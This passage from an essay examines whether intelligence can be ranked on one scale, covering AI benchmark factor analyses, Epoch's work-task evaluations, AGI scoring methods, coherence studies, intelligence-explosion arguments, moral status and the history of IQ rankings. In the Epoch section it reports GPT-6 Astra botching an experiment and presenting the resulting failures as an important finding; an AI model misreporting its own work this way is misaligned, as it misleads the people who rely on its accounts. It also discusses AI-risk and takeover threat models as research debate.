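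Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a much larger figure. Among 19 models with results on the same five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation. One reason is that newer models are better at nearly everything, so even unrelated skills would appear to be connected, just as children's shoe sizes rise with their vocabularies. Krakauer therefore estimated how much each benchmark score rises with release date and subtracted that trend. The first component still accounted for 77% of the remaining variation. Krakauer also cites Ilić and Gignac, who found about 66% across 591 models. So one factor explains much of the difference between machines, probably more than it does between people.

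The factor may be weakening in newer models. Krakauer split the models by release date and used four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among models released after September 2024, when systems that reason at length before answering appeared. This later group had only four models, and Krakauer says the change cannot be confirmed statistically.

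After Krakauer removed the general factor, scores in competition mathematics and advanced science still rose together, as did scores in school arithmetic and short programming tasks, while most other pairs became negatively correlated. The negative correlations are less informative than the positive ones, because removing a factor to which five tests contribute equally leaves remainders that must add up to zero for each model. Their average correlation will therefore be about −0.25 whatever the models are like, and Krakauer found −0.24. The pairs that stayed positive suggest two groups of skills beneath the general factor.

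Other analyses disagree about the number of factors. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with one that found a single factor, and attributes the difference partly to test batteries that cover too few aspects of intelligence.

In its own analysis, Epoch found a weak second component that separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Claude models did better at tasks that require a series of actions on a computer, and worse at vision and some mathematics. Epoch suggests two explanations for the strong first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs all the others, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch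 takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent one, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics.

A ranking of existing models works equally well whether their scores reflect a general ability or only the tasks their developers worked on. The difference matters when someone uses the ranking to predict how a model will do at a new task. If the scores reflect a general ability, a high score should carry over. Otherwise, it carries over only if the developer also worked on the new task.

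Even among existing models, which one ranks highest depends on the choice of tests. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 on Epoch's overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but on software benchmarks alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164. By 23 October, Fable's overall score had risen to 166, matching Astra's earlier score, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

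The index has no natural unit either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the one from 85 to 100. The spacing between scores comes from the assumptions of the statistical model. So the index can show that today's models are far ahead of those of 2023, but not how many times more capable they are.

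### The same models at work

Epoch also tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, using the same requirements they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, and the best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

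Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

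A second round followed in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index. The 17-point gap may partly be luck, because with 11 tasks, as in October, a single task can move an average by up to nine points. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task.

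A different set of work tasks gives the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, but finds it weak at software engineering. Kan and colleagues picked the fields in which they expect advanced AI to matter most and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate, which has an effect like weighting the score. They agree with Lee about this weakness of OpenAI's Astra models but disagree with Hong about which model is better overall, so the profile of strengths and weaknesses seems more reliable here than the overall rank.

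Real freelance projects for paying clients are a still harder test. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of these projects on which people judge an AI's work to be at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index first appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

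Also in November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. This looks like a breakthrough of the kind in Chen and colleagues' third tier. In the same month, leading models failed to complete any of Epoch's office tasks to the standard of an ordinary employee. The comparison is a little unfair, because the proof shows AI at its best and Epoch measured typical work by particular models. Still, nobody would expect a human mathematician capable of such a proof to fail all of Epoch's tasks after a short briefing. The hypothesis has an exact statement, and a proof of it is either valid or not, whereas much of the work in Epoch's tasks depends on judging what is worth saying.

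AI systems have improved quickly on puzzles with clear rules, as they have in mathematics. In 2025, GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a successor to Chollet's grid puzzles. By September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on the next version, ARC-AGI-3, and 98% on the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics benchmark.

The software company MindStudio points out on its blog that Astra took the ARC test with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models in OpenAI's comparison chart had no such help. That weakens the comparison but not Astra's own score. The team that runs the benchmark called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning, but cautioned that it does not prove general intelligence. One reason for caution, under Chollet's definition, is that a near-perfect score shows skill but not how much training it took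 to acquire.

### Ten abilities in one score

Hendrycks and colleagues offer a way to turn such an uneven profile into one number. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they chose ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of factor analyses and that underlies most modern IQ tests. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, so a total of 100 means AGI.

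| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each ability has a maximum score, so this measures how fully a machine covers the human range. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in mathematics. That suits the stated purpose, but the score would be a poor way to rank machines that exceed people in several abilities.

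The total also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that no amount of knowledge compensates for having no memory, and proposes combining the ten scores so that low ones count more. If a system scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 50%. The geometric mean, the square root of the two scores multiplied together, is 30%, and the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight, is 18%. Fourati averages over the whole range of methods from the ordinary to the harmonic mean. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58% (Fourati's figure for its ordinary average) to 24%.

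The stricter method also involves an arbitrary choice. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one part in a million, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1% would give about 39%, more than double, although nobody could detect the difference between those two levels of memory in practice.

Fourati also argues that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on hard reasoning tests such as ARC-AGI-2. This argument has weakened since a model reached 99.9% on the successor to that test, because hardly anyone would conclude that the model has 99.9% of human general intelligence.

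Whether a system counts as generally intelligent also depends on whether "general" means all abilities or most of them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the systems Hendrycks and colleagues tested fail because their definition requires parity across the whole profile of abilities. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asks only that an AI be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. By that standard he calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

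GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and newer models would surely earn more points for reasoning. Gains in the memory score are less certain, given Epoch's board-game results. A model that got full marks for everything else but stored no long-term memories would have a total of 90% and a geometric mean of 25%, using Fourati's replacement for zero. Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same example to warn that their total can be misleading, because such a system would in effect have amnesia. They recommend publishing the profile alongside the score.

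## What a single ranking is used for

Hendrycks and colleagues published their total despite warning that it could mislead. Some comparative psychologists advise their colleagues to stop ranking species by overall intelligence, yet people still say that a crow is cleverer than a sea anemone and ask when machines will overtake humans. A rough ranking can be worth keeping if it serves its purpose, as hotel stars do. People have used intelligence rankings to describe the world, predict what machines will become, decide how to treat animals and justify who governs. Some of these uses need much less than a complete ranking.

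### How people sort sixty different things

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, wanted to test an assumption he saw in arguments about AI risk, that a superintelligent machine would pursue a single goal relentlessly. He asked 14 acquaintances, all with a PhD or working towards one, to help rank 60 things. Four of them listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people, including the one who had listed the organisms, then sorted all 60 by intelligence. Six others sorted them by coherence, meaning how well a thing's behaviour fits the pursuit of one consistent set of goals. Sohl-Dickstein gave each sorter a different random starting order and didn't tell them his hypothesis, which was that smarter things are less coherent.

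Some people ranked living creatures, institutions and machine-learning models by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. In all three categories, the things ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence, even across categories, but differed widely about coherence.

The agreement about intelligence is some evidence that people share a ranking. But the raters were five acquaintances of one researcher, with similar training, and may have learned the same version of the old ladder of nature. To sort 60 things, they also had to order all 1,770 pairs, and they could not answer that a pair was impossible to compare. One rater put every organisation above every individual person because organisations consist of people, and the rater didn't know how else to compare them. Sohl-Dickstein dropped fictional characters from the list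 of people because some raters put them among the humans, some among the organisations and some at the very bottom.

He suggests asking people about pairs instead, such as whether an ostrich or an ant is smarter. If they could also answer "neither" or "can't say", the result would probably be a partial order. That is enough for everyday talk, since hardly anyone needs to compare the intelligence of things as different as an ostrich and a tax office.

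The result about coherence is weaker. In an online discussion of the exercise, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, several commenters argued that the raters had judged how simple a thing is to describe. One gave the example of an oak tree in a box with a lever that releases water. The tree won't pull the lever when it needs water, so it isn't pursuing water by every available means, but it seems coherent because a short description covers nearly everything it does. Sohl-Dickstein had raised a similar worry, that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but do more things that people don't understand. The commenter with the oak tree example also pointed out that people list institutions they have heard of. An institution that is both stupid and muddled rarely becomes famous, so among famous ones intelligence and coherence could seem opposed even if they were unrelated. A commenter on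 *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* added that the question about coherence combined at least two different ideas.

The objection about simplicity may also apply to the intelligence ranking. If people call a thing intelligent because its behaviour is complicated, and coherent because its behaviour is simple, the two rankings will be nearly opposite because both measure the same impression of how complicated the behaviour is.

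In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues measured coherence in AI models directly. They usually gave a model each task at least 30 times. They defined incoherence as the share of a model's total error, from 0 to 1, that comes from giving different answers on different attempts rather than repeating the same wrong answer. Models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer. Larger models in one family were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but equally or more incoherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. The results therefore showed no general rule that smarter models are less coherent. The researchers didn't need to rank different kinds of things by intelligence, because they compared model sizes within one family, though they called size an imperfect proxy for intelligence.

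### Whether an intelligence explosion needs a scale

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Good's definition needs only a partial order, because a machine that is better at every activity ranks higher whatever the weights, as with the centre fielders and the blogger. Nick Bostrom's definition in *Superintelligence* (2014) needs little more, since it requires a mind to greatly exceed humans in "virtually all domains of interest". But Bostrom also describes a machine that first reaches parity with a human, then with all of humanity combined. Parity is harder to define because it depends on how much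 each ability counts, so people who choose different weights will give different dates for it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, uses a single ranking to show how far apart minds are, as well as their order. In his essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he says that the everyday scale of intelligence runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He then draws a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and plenty of room to the right. Order alone can't show that the village idiot and Einstein are close together. They are close when measured by the difference between their brains, but much further apart when measured by how long machines take to get from one to the other. Chess programs took about 30 years to go from amateur tournament play in 1967 to Deep Blue's victory over the world champion. Yudkowsky's suggestion that there is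 room above Einstein is safer, because it requires only that better minds are possible.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that if intelligences have no linear order, intelligence can't be what grows exponentially, because there would be nothing to put on the vertical axis of a graph. Exponential growth also requires more than an order. Suppose successive machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8. Taking logarithms to base 2 changes the scores to 0, 1, 2 and 3, which keeps the order but turns doubling into steady growth. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which Good's argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails.

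Chalmers starts by assuming that intelligence can be measured, and calls a system superintelligent if it is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He then restates the argument without the assumption. This version requires some ability G such that a system with more G can create systems with proportionately more of it. It also requires that humans can create systems with more G than they have, and that some other ability H, one people care about, rises when G rises far enough. G might be programming and H some kind of reasoning.

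To make this exact, let G(x) be a system's level of the ability, and let G′(x) be the highest level that any system created by x could have. Then G amplifies itself if G′ is greater than G for humans and if, for any later systems *a* and *b* where *a* has more G,

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

Suppose humans have a G of 1 and can build a machine with a G of 1.1. If each machine can then build one with a G at least 10% higher than its own, G will pass 100 within 49 generations. If the gains instead shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, G will level off at about 1.21, and there will be no intelligence explosion.

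Chalmers calls the assumption that gains don't shrink in this way a proportionality thesis. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that such assumptions about growth lack enough support. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers regrets that none of his commentators focused on the thesis, since he thinks the argument may largely depend on it. He also repeats a teacher's parody of the argument, in which a superteacher could teach others to be even better teachers, so there should be a teaching explosion. Few people expect one, probably because they doubt that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion has to explain why designing machines is different.

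Chalmers's restatement avoids part of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection because it never adds different abilities together, so it needs no weights for them. The argument needs only some measure of programming for which its assumptions hold, such as how many programs of a certain kind a system can write correctly in a day. This doesn't have to be the one correct measure, so the argument doesn't have to settle how to weight the skills that make up programming, such as planning, writing and finding mistakes. Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would still capture something people care about, and that an explosion in it would be important enough.

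The restatement is still open to the objection that abilities are only weakly connected. Chalmers accepts that abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in machines. He answers that they only have to be correlated in some type of system that people or machines could build. He adds that a system with G need not have H itself, as long as it can create systems that do. For example, a programmer who is poor at chemistry may be able to write a program that is good at it. This is a good answer for abilities that programmers know how to build and test, but a much weaker one for something like wisdom. The high correlations between AI benchmarks don't settle whether abilities are connected in machines, because developers may have worked on every ability at once. So Chalmers needs a scale for one ability, with meaningful ratios, and a profile showing which other abilities rise with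 it.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* reports that realists see superintelligence as the main risk from AI, while pluralists see many separate threats in different areas. But people who hold the profile view can still worry about an intelligence explosion, because they can accept that one ability might grow out of control and that a dangerous one might follow it.

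Danger doesn't depend on overall rank either. One commenter on Sohl-Dickstein's exercise rewrote his argument from the point of view of amoebas, who reassure themselves that humans are too inconsistent to be a threat. Humans are less consistent than amoebas, but they kill amoebas in huge numbers with soap and bleach, usually without noticing. Another commenter proposed replacing intelligence with capability, meaning how good something is at getting more of what it wants. Capability is more relevant to danger, but this definition is close to Legg and Hutter's and has the same problem of weights. Comparing who would win particular conflicts avoids the weights but may not produce a ranking, since A can beat B, B beat C and C beat A, as in rock, paper, scissors.

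### Whether more intelligence gives a stronger moral claim

Halina notes that people's views of an animal's intelligence often affect how they think they should treat it. United States law treats chimpanzees as things that people can own and sell. The legal scholar Steven Wise observed that a judge deciding whether a plaintiff could have a legal right need only check its species. Some philosophers and scientists want chimpanzees to count as persons. One argument is that animals that act intentionally and flexibly are autonomous, and that autonomy is enough for personhood. This argument depends on evidence about particular abilities and a threshold, so it doesn't matter whether chimpanzees are more intelligent than ravens.

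The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that greater intelligence doesn't give a stronger claim to moral concern. Most people agree that a clever person may not use a less clever one for their own ends. Singer concludes that humans can't justify using animals by pointing to their own greater intelligence. In his view, any sentient being, meaning one that can suffer or enjoy things, has interests. Similar interests deserve equal consideration whoever has them, so if a mouse and a professor feel the same amount of pain, their pain matters equally.

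Mental abilities still matter in Singer's view. A person who knows that a painful experiment is coming may dread it for weeks, which a mouse can't do. But a captured wild animal can't understand that its captors mean to release it, so it may be more frightened than a human prisoner. Singer also allows that killing a being that can plan its future may be worse than killing one that can't. These judgements depend on specific abilities, such as foresight, so a profile helps more than an overall rank.

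One reply is that intelligence sets a threshold, and everyone above it has full and equal rights. But a threshold high enough to exclude every animal also excludes newborn babies and some people with severe brain damage. People who want to include them often say that rights depend on belonging to a species whose typical members can reason. Singer objects that this judges individuals by their group instead of by their own characteristics. If rights depend on species membership, they don't depend on how intelligent the individual is, so ranking individuals can't support this reply.

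Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise a further problem. Some people think intelligence matters morally in itself, while others think it matters because it tends to accompany something else, such as sentience. Among animals, intelligence may be a reasonable clue to sentience. Ginsburg and Jablonka, for example, treat one advanced form of learning as a marker of the first conscious animals. Intelligence may be a poor clue to sentience in a strange intelligence, since a program might reason better than any human without feeling anything, or feel something despite doing badly on every test.

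If intelligence matters morally in itself, an AI system with abilities unlike a human's may have a claim to moral concern. But if sentience is what matters, a ranking by intelligence could direct people's concern to the wrong systems. A profile with a separate entry for sentience avoids that mistake, but there is no agreed test for sentience in machines, so their entry would be blank for now.

### Rankings as a reason to rule

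Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, examines how people have used the concept of intelligence. Aristotle ranked people as well as souls, putting men above women and people who work with their minds above those who work with their bodies. He argued in the *Politics* that some people are born to rule and others to obey, and that the rulers are those who possess reason. For much of the next two thousand years, rulers more often claimed power by inheritance or divine right. Cave finds that Aristotle's argument regained its appeal in the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted talented leaders instead of hereditary ones and European powers wanted to justify conquering other peoples.

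In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Francis Galton set out to show that people inherit mental ability and that it determines their success. He invented the word "eugenics". He believed that poor people were poor because they lacked intellect, and that society should therefore discourage them from having children. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet developed a test to identify children who needed special education. Cave notes that the test was not meant for fine rankings, but a group of American psychologists used it to make them. One of them, Lewis Terman, published a revised version in 1916 and predicted that testing would reveal enormous racial differences in intelligence.

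The group then persuaded the US Army to test 1.75 million recruits during the First World War. Carl Brigham used the results in a 1923 book that ranked supposed racial groups, with "Nordic" people at the top and Black Americans at the bottom. Cave writes that Brigham's work contributed to racial segregation and much stricter immigration laws. Brigham later admitted that the analysis was baseless.

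Binet needed only a threshold for deciding which children should get extra help. Brigham needed a complete ranking of whole groups. Anyone who uses such a ranking to justify power also has to assume, among other things, that a group's rank applies to its members. But if two groups' average IQs differ by 3 points, and each group has the usual standard deviation of 15 points, a randomly chosen member of the lower-scoring group will still outscore a randomly chosen member of the higher-scoring group about 44% of the time.

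The other assumption is that greater intelligence gives a right to rule, which doesn't follow from any measurement. Thomas Jefferson enslaved people and wanted an aristocracy of "virtue and talents", but he also wrote, in a letter that Singer quotes, that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him the lord of other people. Replacing the ranking with a profile of abilities would help less than rejecting this assumption, because rulers can always pick the ability that flatters them, as Aristotle picked reason.

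Cave takes no position on the science of general intelligence, and says that this history doesn't discredit all mental testing. He doesn't want people to give up the word, but he wants them to recognise the values it carries. He thinks those values influence fears about AI, because people who have learned that the more intelligent naturally rule will expect superintelligent machines to enslave them. The researcher Kate Crawford observed in 2016 that the loudest warnings about superintelligence came from affluent white men. Cave thinks this expectation helps explain why, since their own position has long rested on a claim to superior intelligence.

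The idea that greater intelligence gives a right to rule may explain why some people feared intelligent machines, but it doesn't show that they were wrong. Good's argument is about what a machine could do, whether or not it had a right to do it. People who pour bleach down a drain can kill amoebas without believing they have a right to rule them.
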